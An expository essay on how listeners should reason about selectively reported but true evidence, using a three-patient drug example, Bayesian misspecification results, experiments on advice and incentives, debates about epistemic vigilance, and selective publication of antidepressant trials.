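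Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that in the long run, beliefs concentrate on whichever of the hypotheses under consideration fits the data best, even if none of them fits well. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives the example of a signal that comes up *a* two-thirds of the time. The observer considers only two possibilities, that *a* comes up four-fifths of the time or half the time. Four-fifths fits better, because its divergence from the actual frequency is 0.049, compared with 0.057 for half, so the observer ends up certain of four-fifths, which is false.

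The table shows the same calculation for the three-patients example. It gives the average change in log-odds per report, which is positive for movement towards the truth and negative for movement away. The last row is a baseline in which the speaker draws the record at random and the listener knows this.

| Speaker | Listener | If the drug is good | If the drug is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | Credulous | +1.16 | +1.16 |
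| Informative | Vigilant | −0.07 | +2.70 |
| Persuasive | Credulous | +1.63 | −0.26 |
| Persuasive | Vigilant | +0.47 | +1.08 |
| Random | Literal | +0.55 | +0.55 |

The two negative values are for listeners who are wrong about the speaker. When a persuasive speaker reports on a bad drug, 58% of the records (37 in 64) show an improvement. The credulous listener expects 84% from a good drug and 16% from a bad one. Because 58% is closer to 84% (a divergence of 0.20, against 0.46 for 16%), this listener becomes increasingly certain that the bad drug is good. A literal listener makes the same mistake more slowly, at 0.17 per report.

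Being wrong about the speaker does not always do harm. If the drug is good, the credulous listener learns this from the persuasive speaker faster than the vigilant listener does, at 1.63 per report against 0.47. But the credulous listener would also come to believe that a bad drug was good, though more slowly.

A speaker can also choose misleading evidence quite often without misleading the credulous listener in the long run. With a bad drug, the speaker's main opportunity to mislead is a trial in which exactly one patient improved. The credulous listener drifts towards the false conclusion only if the speaker shows the lone success in more than 22 out of 27 such trials, or about 81%. At exactly 22 out of 27, the speaker shows successes and failures equally often, so the two hypotheses fit equally well. The listener's belief then keeps swinging between near-certainty that the drug is good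 and near-certainty that it is bad. Berk showed that when several hypotheses tie for the best fit, beliefs need not converge on any of them.

### The cost of too much suspicion

The other minus sign is for a listener who is certain that an honest speaker is biased. This listener expects a failure in 1 report out of 64 if the drug is good and in 27 out of 64 if it is bad. An informative speaker with a good drug actually shows a failure in 10 out of 64. The listener ends up believing that the drug is bad, even though 10 is closer to 1 than to 27, because ten times as many failures as expected is harder to explain by chance than about a third as many. The reports' divergence from what the listener expects is 0.23 for a good drug and 0.16 for a bad one.

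Fixed suspicion can therefore lead a listener to a false conclusion as well as slow them down, and further honest reports only strengthen that conclusion. The same listener learns that a bad drug is bad faster than anyone else in the table, at 2.70 per report, but this is because they overreact to every failure, whether the drug is good or bad.

The drift towards the false conclusion is very slight, however, and depends on the numbers in the example. If good drugs helped 80% of patients and bad ones 20%, the suspicious listener would move towards the truth about a good drug by 0.20 per report. With 70% and 30%, the listener would move away from it by 0.24 per report. The listener would also correctly conclude that the drug was good if the speaker really were slightly biased. If the speaker showed the success in more than about an eighth of the trials with only one, reported failures would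 be rare enough for the listener to reach that conclusion.

What a credulous listener learns, and how fast, depends just as much on the numbers. If a bad drug helped 20% of patients and a good one 80%, fewer than half of a persuasive speaker's reports on the bad drug would show an improvement, and even the credulous listener would slowly learn the truth. But if the original drugs were tested on five patients a round instead of three, the persuasive speaker would have a success to report far more often. The credulous listener would then move towards the false conclusion at 1.13 per report, more than four times as fast as with three patients.

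### How many reports it takes

A listener who starts at even odds must gain 2.94 in log-odds to be 95% sure. Dividing 2.94 by the average change per report and rounding up gives a typical number of reports needed. The actual number varies by chance, so the table also shows how likely each listener is to be at least 95% sure of the truth, or of the false conclusion, after ten reports.

| Speaker | Listener | Drug | Reports to reach 95% | Sure of the truth after ten | Sure of the falsehood after ten |
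|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | Credulous | Either | 3 | 99% | Under 1% |
| Informative | Vigilant | Good | 45, to the falsehood | 18% | 20% |
| Informative | Vigilant | Bad | 2 | Over 99% | Under 1% |
| Persuasive | Credulous | Good | 2 | Over 99% | Under 1% |
| Persuasive | Credulous | Bad | 12, to the falsehood | 21% | 58% |
| Persuasive | Vigilant | Good | 7 | 85% | Under 1% |
| Persuasive | Vigilant | Bad | 3 | 87% | Under 1% |
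| Random | Literal | Either | 6 | 78% | Under 1% |

The figure of 45 is an average that describes hardly any listener. For the suspicious listener, one failure cancels about six improvements, so a few records either way make a large difference. After 45 honest reports on a good drug, this listener has a 27% chance of being more than 99% sure of the truth and a 41% chance of being more than 99% sure of the falsehood. The chance of leaning the wrong way reaches 95% only after about 1,200 reports. In practice, the main harm of excessive suspicion in this example is that the listener's conclusion about a good drug is close to a coin toss, yet often held with great confidence.

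The example is simple enough for the table to give exact chances. For more complicated evidence, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a theorem that puts a lower bound on the probability that a given number of observations will produce a strong likelihood ratio in favour of the truth. The bound is deliberately cautious. For the credulous listener and the informative speaker, it guarantees a 95% chance of being 95% sure only after 65 reports, although eight are enough.

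### Slower than what?

Fang and colleagues found that vigilant listeners learn more slowly. The same is true in the three-patients example if the vigilant listener is compared with a credulous listener who hears an informative speaker. The credulous listener learns at 1.16 per report, while the vigilant listener, who hears the persuasive speaker, learns at 1.08 if the drug is bad and 0.47 if it is good. Most of the delay is in recognising good drugs. The vigilant listener needs six improvements in a row to be 95% sure that a drug is good, but only one failure at the outset to be as sure that it is bad.

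Comparing the persuasive speaker with random records gives a different answer. One randomly drawn record per round yields 0.55 for either kind of drug, so the vigilant listener learns faster from a persuasive speaker if the drug is bad and a little more slowly if it is good. This is another case in which selected evidence is more informative than the same amount of random evidence. But the advantage takes time to appear. After a single report on a good drug, the listener gives the truth an average probability of 62.5% if the record was drawn at random and 62.1% if a persuasive speaker chose it. After ten reports, the listener is more likely to be 95% sure of the truth with the persuasive speaker than with random records, for either kind of drug.

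A listener who saw all three records every round would learn at a rate of 1.65 per report. With an informative speaker, who reports a single record, the listener learns at 70% of that rate. With a persuasive speaker, a vigilant listener learns at 66% of that rate if the drug is bad, but only 29% if it is good. In this example, a sponsor with a good drug therefore loses most from being known as a persuader. Doctors rightly discount its reports, so they take more than twice as long to recognise the drug's quality as they would if the sponsor were known to be informative.

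### Reports that fit neither hypothesis

A credulous listener who hears 100 reports from a persuasive speaker about a bad drug will see about 58 improvements. The listener expects about 84 from a good drug and about 16 from a bad one. The observed number is about seven standard deviations from 84 and almost twelve from 16, so by the listener's own model it should practically never happen. The listener still ends up with odds of about 500 billion to one that the drug is good.

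Bayes' rule produces this result because it only compares the hypotheses that the listener started with. Liang describes a more extreme case, in which an observer is certain that one of two signals, *a* and *b*, is more common than the other by a fixed proportion, but doesn't know which. If the observer sees nothing but *a*, the sequence becomes less and less probable under either hypothesis. The observer still becomes certain that *a* is the more common signal, and equally certain that *b* will soon start to appear in the expected proportion.

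Listeners who react less strongly than Bayes' rule requires can do better here. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study a cautious learner who moves only part of the way after each observation:

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × the belief that Bayes' rule gives

The weight γ shrinks as the number of observations *n* grows, for example as 1/*n*. Bervoets and colleagues prove that the cautious learner's predictions approach those of the best-fitting *mixture* of the hypotheses, whereas a Bayesian learner's predictions approach those of the best-fitting single hypothesis. If one of the hypotheses is exactly right, the cautious learner still eventually finds it.

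In the three-patients example, a credulous but cautious listener who heard a persuasive speaker report on a bad drug would settle on a 61% probability that the drug is good, because a mixture of 61% good and 39% bad predicts that the speaker will show an improvement 58% of the time, which is exactly what happens. A suspicious but cautious listener who heard an honest speaker report on a good drug would settle on 65%. Both listeners predict the reports perfectly and never become sure of a falsehood, but they also never learn which kind of drug it is, and the first still thinks the bad drug is more likely good than bad. Caution limits the harm from a wrong model of the speaker but doesn't correct the model. It also slows learning for listeners whose model was right.

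### Real studies and false beliefs

The same drift can appear when listeners hear from honest sources as well as a selective one. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates the tobacco industry's practice of promoting independent research that suited it. In the model, an old treatment works half the time and a new one slightly more often, say 55% of the time. Scientists test the new treatment and share their results with one another. Policy makers run no tests. They start out sceptical of the new treatment and update by Bayes' rule on results from some of the scientists and from a propagandist. The propagandist shares only the scientists' real results that favour the old treatment.

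In many of the simulations, the scientists reached the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite. Weatherall and colleagues explain that the scientists' reports on average raise the policy makers' belief in the better treatment, while the propagandist's reports lower it, and the stronger effect eventually prevails. If the propagandist's effect is stronger, a longer scientific debate moves the policy makers further from the truth, just as further reports do for the credulous listener.

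The outcome depends on how many misleading results honest research produces. If a treatment works 55% of the time, about 26% of studies with ten patients will find that it worked for fewer than half of the patients, compared with 13% of studies with 100 patients and fewer than 0.1% of those with 1,000. In the simulations, large studies therefore left the propagandist with almost nothing to share. Policy makers did better when they listened to more of the scientists. They often did worse when the added scientists were ones they did not listen to, because the propagandist then had more results to choose from.

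Propagandists who paid for their own research did best by splitting it into the smallest possible studies. With 1,000 patients, they could run 1,000 one-patient studies and publish only the roughly 450 failures.

Part of the effect arose because a policy maker could hear about the same study from both a scientist and the propagandist and count it twice. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this double counting, the propagandist had less influence but the pattern was similar. The simulated policy makers never ask why the propagandist shares some studies and not others, so the simulations show the harm from credulity but don't test how well vigilant policy makers would do.

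### Reporter and Audience

Zack Davis illustrates the same problem with two short computer programs in a 2019 post. A random process produces the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 3/16 and 1/16. A program called Reporter receives the outcomes and passes a list to a second program, Audience, which estimates the probabilities by counting the numbers on the list, as a literal listener would. When Reporter passes on everything, Audience's estimates from 100,000 outcomes are almost exactly right.

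Another version of Reporter passes on every 4 but only a fifth of the other numbers. Every report is true, but Audience now puts the probability of a 4 at 25% instead of about 6%. More data would only make Audience's estimate of the wrong figure more precise. Checking whether the reports fit its conclusion would not reveal the error, because Audience can fit any set of frequencies and its false answer matches the reports perfectly. The credulous listener in the three-patients example, by contrast, could notice that there were too few improvements for a good drug and too many for a bad one.

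If Audience knew Reporter's rule, it could correct the distortion by counting each 1, 2 and 3 five times. The proportions would then return to 1/2, 1/4, 3/16 and 1/16, and Audience's only remaining disadvantage would be having fewer outcomes to learn from.

Davis's third truthful Reporter passes on every outcome, but describes both 1s and 4s as "1 or 4". Audience counts half of these reports as 1s and half as 4s, and so estimates 28% for each number. Knowing the rule is much less useful here. Audience can then recognize that the even split is unjustified and that 1s and 4s together make up about 56% of outcomes, but can't learn from any number of such reports how much of that 56% is 4s.

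## Judging a speaker whose motives are uncertain

A listener who knows a speaker's rule for choosing what to report can often correct for it, as Audience could, but listeners seldom know the rule. In the three-patients example, the credulous and vigilant listeners were each certain of the speaker's motives, and either could become sure of a falsehood if they had the motives wrong. A more careful listener is uncertain about both the drug and the speaker's motives, and uses each report to learn about both at once.

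### One record, two conclusions

Suppose the listener thinks that the drug is equally likely to be good or bad, and that the speaker is equally likely to be informative or purely persuasive. This gives four equally likely combinations. The table shows the probability of each kind of record under each combination, in 64ths.

| Drug | Speaker | Improved | Not improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Informative | 54 | 10 |
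| Good | Persuasive | 63 | 1 |
| Bad | Informative | 10 | 54 |
| Bad | Persuasive | 37 | 27 |

A listener who sees a record of improvement needs only the numbers in that column, which add up to 164. The two rows for a good drug total 117, so the probability that the drug is good is 117/164, or about 71%. The two rows for a persuasive speaker total 100, so the probability that the speaker is persuasive rises from 50% to about 61%.

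The figure of 71% is a little below the midpoint between the credulous listener's 84% and the vigilant listener's 63%. A persuasive speaker shows improvements more often than an informative one, so a record of improvement is a reason to suspect the speaker. A record of no improvement lowers the probability that the speaker is persuasive to 30% and the probability that the drug is good to 12%.

From then on, anything the listener learns about the drug is also evidence about the speaker. If a doctor who has seen one favourable record learns from another source that the drug is bad, the probability that the speaker is persuasive rises from 61% to 79% (37 out of 47). If the drug turns out to be good, that probability falls to 54%.

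Over many reports, this listener can work out both the drug's quality and the speaker's motives, because each combination produces a different rate of improvements, of 84%, 98%, 16% and 58% in the order of the table. This listener therefore has a hypothesis that fits about 58 improvements in 100 reports, which the credulous listener lacked. But learning takes longer. When a persuasive speaker reports on a bad drug, the listener has to rule out an informative speaker with a good drug and some bad luck. It typically takes about 15 reports to become 95% sure that the drug is bad, compared with three for a listener who knows the speaker's motives. When an informative speaker reports on a good drug, it takes about 18 instead of three. The listener still avoids both the credulous listener's lasting error and the drawbacks of fixed suspicion.

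### When the reports cannot settle it

This success depends on the listener's knowing that the speaker chose from three patients. A persuasive speaker with more patients to choose from can show an improvement more often, even if the drug is bad.

| Patients the speaker chooses from | Reports that show an improvement, if the drug is bad |
|---|---|
| 3 | 58% |
| 4 | 68% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 6 | 82% |
| 7 | 87% |
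| 10 | 94% |

An informative speaker with three patients and a good drug shows an improvement in 84% of reports, which falls between the rates for a persuasive speaker with six patients and one with seven. A listener who doesn't know how many patients there were will find it very hard to tell the informative speaker from the persuasive one. Becoming 95% sure would typically take about 1,700 reports if the persuasive speaker had six patients, and about 1,400 if they had seven. If the persuasive speaker had seven patients in just under half of the rounds and six in the rest, the rates would match exactly, and no number of reports would distinguish the two speakers.

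Two listeners who start with different opinions of such a speaker may never agree. Suppose two doctors each think there is a 50% chance that a drug is good. Both know that the company either reports informatively on three patients or persuasively on this mixture of six and seven. The first doctor is 90% confident that the company is informative, and the second is 10% confident. They then read the same thousand reports, 84% of which show an improvement. An informative company with a bad drug would report far fewer improvements, and a persuasive company with a good drug would report almost only improvements, so the doctors can rule out both cases. The drug must therefore be good if the company is informative and bad if it is persuasive. The first doctor ends up 90% sure that the drug is good and the second 90% sure that it is bad, although neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

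Even a listener who knows the number of patients can face this problem if they don't know whether the speaker wants the drug to look good or bad. Suppose a half-hearted critic of a good drug chooses one of three patients to report. The critic reports an improvement if all three patients improved, does so in 10 of every 27 trials in which exactly two did, and otherwise reports a failure. The critic then reports an improvement 58% of the time, exactly as often as a persuasive sponsor with a bad drug. To tell the two apart, the listener needs other evidence about the speaker, such as what the speaker stands to gain.

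### How an incentive explains away advice

Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, model a listener who uses this kind of evidence to judge a recommendation. Here too, the speaker weights the listener's reward by λ (benevolence) and their own by 1 − λ, and the total is the joint reward. The speaker chooses what to say by predicting what a listener who took the advice at face value would do:

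probability of saying *u* ∝ exp(α × expected joint reward after *u*)

As before, α sets how strongly the speaker favours better options. The vigilant listener considers every combination of the listener's reward, the speaker's reward and λ, and estimates how likely the speaker would be to give this advice in each case. Adding up the cases gives the probability that the advice is good, as adding up the rows did in the drug example.

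When either of two causes could have produced an event, learning that one was present makes the other less likely. Statisticians call this "explaining away". For example, a friend might recommend a credit card because it is good for the listener or because the friend will get a bonus. If the listener knows about the bonus, the recommendation is weaker evidence that the card is good.

A small version of the model shows how this works. Suppose one of two cards is worth 1 to the listener and the other is worth nothing. Each is equally likely to be the better card, and the friend knows which it is. The friend recommends the first card, and may receive a bonus of 1 for doing so. Let α be 4 and λ be 0.5. Without a bonus, the friend recommends the better card 88% of the time, so the listener should be 88% sure that the first card is better. With the bonus, the friend recommends the first card 98%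 of the time if it is better and 50% of the time if it is worse, because in the second case the bonus exactly balances the harm to the listener. The recommendation is then only about twice as likely when the first card is better as when it is worse, so the listener should be 66% sure.

| Benevolence (λ) | Probability that the card is better, if the friend gets no bonus | The same, if the friend gets a bonus |
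|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 66% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 96% |

The bonus hardly matters for a very benevolent friend, who would not mislead the listener for it. It also hardly matters for a very selfish one, whose advice was already of little use. Suppose a listener thinks that λ is 0.5 and that there is a 50% chance of a bonus. After hearing the recommendation, the listener should be 75% sure that the card is better and should raise the probability of a bonus to 60%.

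### Friends, strangers and referral bonuses

Oktar and colleagues first tested the model on 77 Americans, who imagined someone recommending a credit card to them. As the model predicts, participants trusted the recommendation more when they saw the recommender as more altruistic. When a stranger stood to receive a bonus, some ratings fell below the neutral point, meaning participants thought the card might be worse than others.

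*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* reports two larger experiments. In the first, 626 American adults judged a credit card, a house or a prescription. For the card, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and received a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants rated the card for all 16 combinations of adviser and bonus, then rated how much each adviser cared about them and how good each bonus would be to receive. The researchers used these ratings as inputs to the model, along with three adjustable numbers.

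Larger incentives made participants trust the advice less, but this effect was weaker for advisers they saw as benevolent. Across the 16 combinations, the model's average predictions correlated with participants' average answers at 0.96 for the card, 0.94 for the house and 0.99 for the prescription. The correlation was weaker for individual participants, averaging 0.60, and was zero or negative for 15% of them.

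A much simpler rule did about as well as the Bayesian model, so these high correlations do not show that people reason as the model does. The rule subtracts the adviser's incentive from the adviser's benevolence and has no adjustable numbers. It scored slightly better on the Akaike Information Criterion (AIC), a measure similar to the WAIC (31,772 against 32,432, where lower is better). The rule and the model each explained about 32% of the variation in answers. The Bayesian model did better only at predicting how much each increase in the incentive would change a participant's answer, an effect that depends on who is giving the advice.

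The second experiment separated the two accounts by linking the adviser's reward to the listener's. The 555 participants learned, for example, that the person who recommended the card would split the referral bonus equally with the person who signed up. The simple rule still predicts that a larger bonus will reduce trust, but the Bayesian model predicts that it will increase trust, because what is good for the adviser is now probably good for the listener too.

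Participants gave higher ratings when the incentives were larger. The Bayesian model's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the average answers in all three scenarios, while the simple rule's correlations were negative (−0.59 for the card, −0.21 for the house and −0.49 for the prescription). A rule that *added* the incentive to benevolence would have predicted these answers well, but would have failed in the first experiment. People might still switch between two simple rules depending on the situation, which would produce much the same answers as the Bayesian model.

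Shared incentives may also have raised the ratings for reasons largely unrelated to trust in the adviser. Someone who will receive half of a $1,000 bonus has a reason to want the card whoever recommends it. Participants in the other two scenarios may have had similar reasons, since they learned that houses with high commissions sold at steep discounts and that drug companies paid doctors based on their past success in treating patients. The model allows for this direct effect with a number ρ, which is 0 if the friend's and listener's rewards are unrelated and 1 if they always match. If ρ is 0.5, learning that the friend gains from the first card raises the probability that it is good for the listener from 50% to 75% before the friend has said anything. With λ again at 0.5, a listener who hears a recommendation is 85% sure the card is good if there is a bonus and 71% sure if there is none.

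The researchers also explained the link to participants, corrected those who misunderstood it, and excluded 83 who still did not understand it. So the experiment shows that people can use a shared incentive when they know about it, but it does not show how often they would notice one on their own.

Neither experiment tested selective truths. An adviser who calls a card "the best" is giving an opinion, which may be false, and the listener must decide how much to believe it. In Oktar and colleagues' simulations, the listener learned nothing from a completely selfish adviser. But a purely persuasive speaker in the three-patients example still moves a vigilant listener from 50% to 63%, because the record must be genuine. Someone who treated a palter like a selfish recommendation would ignore this information. People who discount a friend's advice because of a bonus may still not ask which other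 facts the friend could have mentioned, which is a different inference that many receivers in the urn and number games did not fully make.

Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, are likewise better at judging motives in a simple story than at allowing for them elsewhere. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on such scenarios. The answers of four leading models correlated with the Bayesian model's predictions at about 0.8 to 0.9, but the correlations were below 0.2 for the three tested on 300 real YouTube sponsorships. A reminder to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives raised these correlations to 0.31 at best. In *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026), malicious advice lowered the success rate of six newer models by an average of 41 percentage points,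 although the same models could usually tell harmful advice from helpful advice when asked to rate it.

### Whether people are built to be vigilant

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have evolved mental mechanisms that protect them from being misinformed. In their view, other people's interests are a bigger danger than other people's mistakes. Others are wrong no more often than we are, and they know things that we don't, so we might benefit from trusting their competence, even blindly. But a speaker wants to affect the listener in some way, and a false belief may serve that purpose better than a true one. People nevertheless communicate constantly, which suggests to Sperber and colleagues that listeners adjust their trust well enough to gain on average.

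Sperber and colleagues argue that vigilance is compatible with trust, and compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but they also watch where others are going, usually without realizing it, and pay more attention when someone looks careless or aggressive.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues argued that people start by accepting whatever they hear. In one of their experiments, participants read statements about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. They cite later experiments by Uri Hasson and others, which found no automatic acceptance of statements that would matter if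 false, such as "Patrick is a good father".

Shieber, in *An Idle and Most False Imposition*, accepts that people are vigilant but denies that their vigilance is directed at the truth. His main evidence is that people are poor at detecting lies. He quotes psychologists Paul Ekman and Maureen O'Sullivan, who wrote in 1991 that average accuracy in earlier studies had rarely been above 60%, when guessing would give 50%. Studies found customs inspectors and police officers unreliable too. People also judge competence by appearance. In one study, adults and even children who judged politicians only from photographs picked the winners of real elections more than 70% of the time, although faces are no guide to competence.

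Shieber argues that vigilance takes mental effort, so it would not be worthwhile unless it tracked something reliably. He therefore rejects the suggestion that it is aimed at the truth and often misses. He proposes that people really monitor social status, which they judge much more accurately. In one study he cites, people could tell from candid photographs which of two colleagues ranked higher, and their answers correlated with the actual rankings at about 0.6 to 0.7.

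Defenders of Sperber and colleagues can reply that catching a liar by face, voice or wording is only one kind of vigilance, and not the most useful against palterers. In the three-patients example, a listener who could judge from manner, with 60% accuracy, whether a speaker was persuasive or informative would change their estimate after a favourable record from 71% to 69% or 73%, respectively. Knowing the speaker's motives for certain would change it to 63% or 84%. Listeners who read faces very badly can therefore still learn a lot by asking who is paying the speaker. Status also does not explain the credit card experiments, in which the same friend became less convincing as the bonus grew.

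But Shieber has a good reply to the credit card evidence. The card was imaginary, so no answer about it was right or wrong, and the experiment could not show that participants' suspicion brought them closer to the truth. The urn and number games did have right answers, and there receivers allowed for the sender's motives, but not by enough. The amount people communicate doesn't prove that they are good at spotting deception either, because listeners could gain on average without much vigilance if most speakers had little reason to mislead them. The evidence so far supports a weaker claim than either side's, which is that people respond to motives that someone points out to them, but often too little when the speaker has selected the evidence.

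### Speakers who want to seem neutral

If listeners become suspicious of a one-sided case, a speaker may include something from the other side. Some participants in the Stick Contest expected contestants to do this. *Stronger evidence isn't always better* (Perfors, Navarro and Shafto, 2018) examines what people choose to report when almost all the evidence points one way.

In one study, 566 people imagined being journalists who wanted to report accurately and be a trusted source. Each read interviews with five, ten or fifteen people about climate change or a political candidate. All but one of the interviewees were 90–96% confident of a claim, such as that humans are causing climate change, and the other was only 4% confident. Participants could quote up to three interviewees. Most quoted the dissenter, and they did so about as often with fifteen interviewees as with five.

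With five interviewees, quoting the dissenter and two others gives a fairly accurate picture, because their confidence averages 63%, compared with 75% for the whole group. With fifteen, the whole group averages 87%, so quoting three people from the majority, who average 93%, would be much closer than quoting the dissenter and two others. Many participants therefore gave a less accurate picture than they could have, even though they had no agenda about the claim itself.

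Another 571 people read articles that quoted two or three of these interviewees. When the article quoted no dissenter, readers were much more likely to call the journalist biased. But their average confidence in the claim was also higher, at 82.8%, compared with 69.0% when the article included a dissenter. The average in the groups of ten and fifteen was 84–87%, so the articles that looked biased left readers closer to the truth.

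A speaker who cares only about what readers believe after one article should therefore have left the dissenter out. A speaker who also values a reputation for fairness has a reason to include one. Perfors and colleagues caution that they did not establish this motive. Their participants may have wanted to express doubt or show the full range of opinion, or they may have given too much weight to a rare view.

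Feigning neutrality can weaken a persuader's case. In the three-patients example, a listener who is unsure of the speaker's motives reaches 82% confidence in the drug after seeing two records of improvement. If the speaker instead shows a failure first, to appear honest, and then an improvement, the listener reaches only 28%. The failure makes the speaker seem more trustworthy, but its evidence against the drug outweighs that gain.

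A sponsor gives up much less by being candid about something other than its own product. Suppose it first shows failures from trials of three drugs that it does not sell, and a doctor assumes that a persuasive sponsor would have promoted those drugs as well. The probability that the sponsor is informative rises from 50% to 92%. One favourable record about the sponsor's own drug then brings the doctor's confidence in that drug to 82% instead of 71%, close to the credulous listener's 84%. The doctor's only mistake is to assume that the sponsor has the same motives whatever it talks about.

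### A false picture of how the speaker distorts

*The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general account of listeners facing speakers who may hide their goals. The principle comes from the historian Baruch Halpern and is named after an Assyrian king whose annals turned small successes into great ones. Halpern advises asking what the least impressive event is that could have led to a claim. For example, a king who boasts that he conquered Egypt may have only raided a border post. Halpern applies the same method to the biblical story of King David, much of which he regards as propaganda from the reign of David's son Solomon. He concludes that the only murder in the story that David probably didn't commit is the one the text accuses him of.

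Conradie and colleagues represent a speaker's habits of distortion as arrows between possible states of the world. An arrow from *s* to *s′* means that the speaker might report *s′* when the truth is *s*. A listener who hears *s′* can therefore conclude that the truth is one of the states with an arrow to *s′*. The model covers lying as well as paltering, but speakers can lie only within limits set by what their audience already knows or by their own limited ability to plan a lie.

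The same method works for the three-patients example if the arrows lead from the possible trial results to the records a speaker might show. If the speaker is informative, arrows lead to a record of improvement from the results in which two or three patients improved. If the speaker is persuasive, there is also an arrow from the result in which only one did. A listener who is unsure which kind of speaker this is must allow for all three arrows, and can conclude only that at least one patient improved. The method is simpler than Bayes' rule because it needs no probabilities, but the listener therefore cannot use it to work out that the drug is 71% likely to be good.

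In longer exchanges, listeners form their picture of the arrows as they go, and a speaker can mislead them about it. Conradie and colleagues compare this to a conjurer who lets the audience think he is cheating in one way so that they miss the real trick. A palterer could do the same without stating anything false. Suppose a company lets doctors find out that it always shows an improved patient if it can, and publishes a few early trials with three patients each. The doctors become vigilant and adjust for this in every later report, assuming that the company chose from three patients. If the company has started choosing from ten, it can show an improved patient in 94% of its reports on a bad drug. Because the doctors still assume three, they expect 98% from a good drug and 58% from a bad one, so after about ten reports they will typically be 95% sure that the drug is good.

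## What a listener can ask for

The doctors who thought the company was still choosing from three patients, rather than ten, could have avoided their mistake by finding out the number. To use the Bayesian model, a listener needs several such facts about the speaker, and can try to learn each one by asking.

### Five questions

It helps to ask first what the speaker wants people to believe, because the same evidence means different things from different speakers. A record of improvement on a drug counts for less from the drug's sponsor than from a speaker who only wants to inform, and for more from a rival. The question doesn't help if the speaker has hidden the agenda, or if the listener treats an agenda as proof that the claim is false. A sponsor with a good drug also wants doctors to think well of it.

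The listener can then imagine that the facts were the other way round, and ask how likely the same speaker would have been to say the same thing. People tend to leave this half of the likelihood ratio out. Even with a bad drug, the sponsor of a three-patient trial would usually have had an improved patient to show, so one such patient's record is only weak evidence for the drug. The method can fail if the listener overlooks what else the speaker could have said. Someone who forgets that the sponsor could have said "most" will take "some patients improved" as good news instead of bad.

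A direct question needs the speaker's cooperation, and its wording matters. If a doctor asks how the trial went, the sponsor can reply that some patients improved, but that reply plainly doesn't answer whether more than half did. Good questions call for a yes, a no, a number or a name, and they specify the period and the person. The car buyer could have asked how many times the car had failed to start in the past year. After hearing about the company's account, Bronston's questioner could have asked whether Bronston had ever had one in his own name.

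A speaker who is asked a precise question has to answer, lie or visibly dodge. If every sponsor who could truthfully say yes does so, a refusal is as bad as a no, and the probability that the drug is good falls to 16%. But some speakers have innocent reasons for refusing, such as confidentiality. If a fifth of the sponsors who could say yes refuse anyway, a refusal should lower the probability only to 27%. The listener also has to check that the reply answers the question. In the land sale, sellers asked about the buyer's plans, and nearly all who got a palter accepted it. A precise question can also be the wrong one. For example, "Did more than half improve?" leaves out how many would have improved without the drug.

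The listener should also ask how many items there were to choose from and how the speaker chose the ones presented, since a success that a sponsor picked from a large pool means very little. The listener should ask this separately about patients, trials, outcomes and ways of analysing the data, because a speaker can answer truthfully about one while selecting among another.

Often the listener cannot check the answer. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) finds that this makes any set of reported data less informative, although evidence that sharply distinguishes the possibilities partly makes up for the loss. Looking for signs of selection in the data does not help much. In the paper's model, a sender can do about as well as possible by claiming a somewhat inflated result and supplying a large body of genuine data that looks as it would if the claim were true.

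Finally, the listener can look for a source who has a reason to mention what the first speaker left out. Suppose a rival company, which wants the drug to look bad, can also show one record from the same three patients. If even the rival shows an improved patient, all three must have improved, and the listener should be 96% sure that the drug is good. If the rival shows a failure, one or two improved, and the listener is back at 50%. A second source doesn't help if it just repeats the first or shares its interests.

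In drug research, reported results differ depending on the source. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials in which different parties tested the same pairs of psychiatric drugs. A drug looked substantially more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. Observable features of the trials did not explain the difference, but selective publication accounted for an important part of it.

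### What the regulator held and what the journals printed

Antidepressants offer an unusually good test of these questions because there are two sets of reports on the same trials, one submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and one published in journals. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compares the two sets for 12 drugs that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2004. A company seeking approval must register its trials with the FDA, state beforehand which outcome it will measure and how it will analyse the results, and hand over the raw data afterwards. Journals, by contrast, contain only what companies submit and editors accept.

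The FDA had 74 trials with 12,564 patients. It judged a trial positive if the drug clearly beat a placebo on the outcome named in advance. It judged a trial "questionable" if the drug did not clearly beat the placebo on that outcome but did well on several others, or if the trial failed in some other way that left the result unclear.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
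|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared positive. The FDA counted 38 positive trials out of 74, or 51%.

The doctor could easily have guessed what the sponsors wanted people to believe, but the sponsors may not have done all the selecting. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. The difference matters for assigning blame and finding a remedy, but hardly matters to a reader, who needs the same correction either way.

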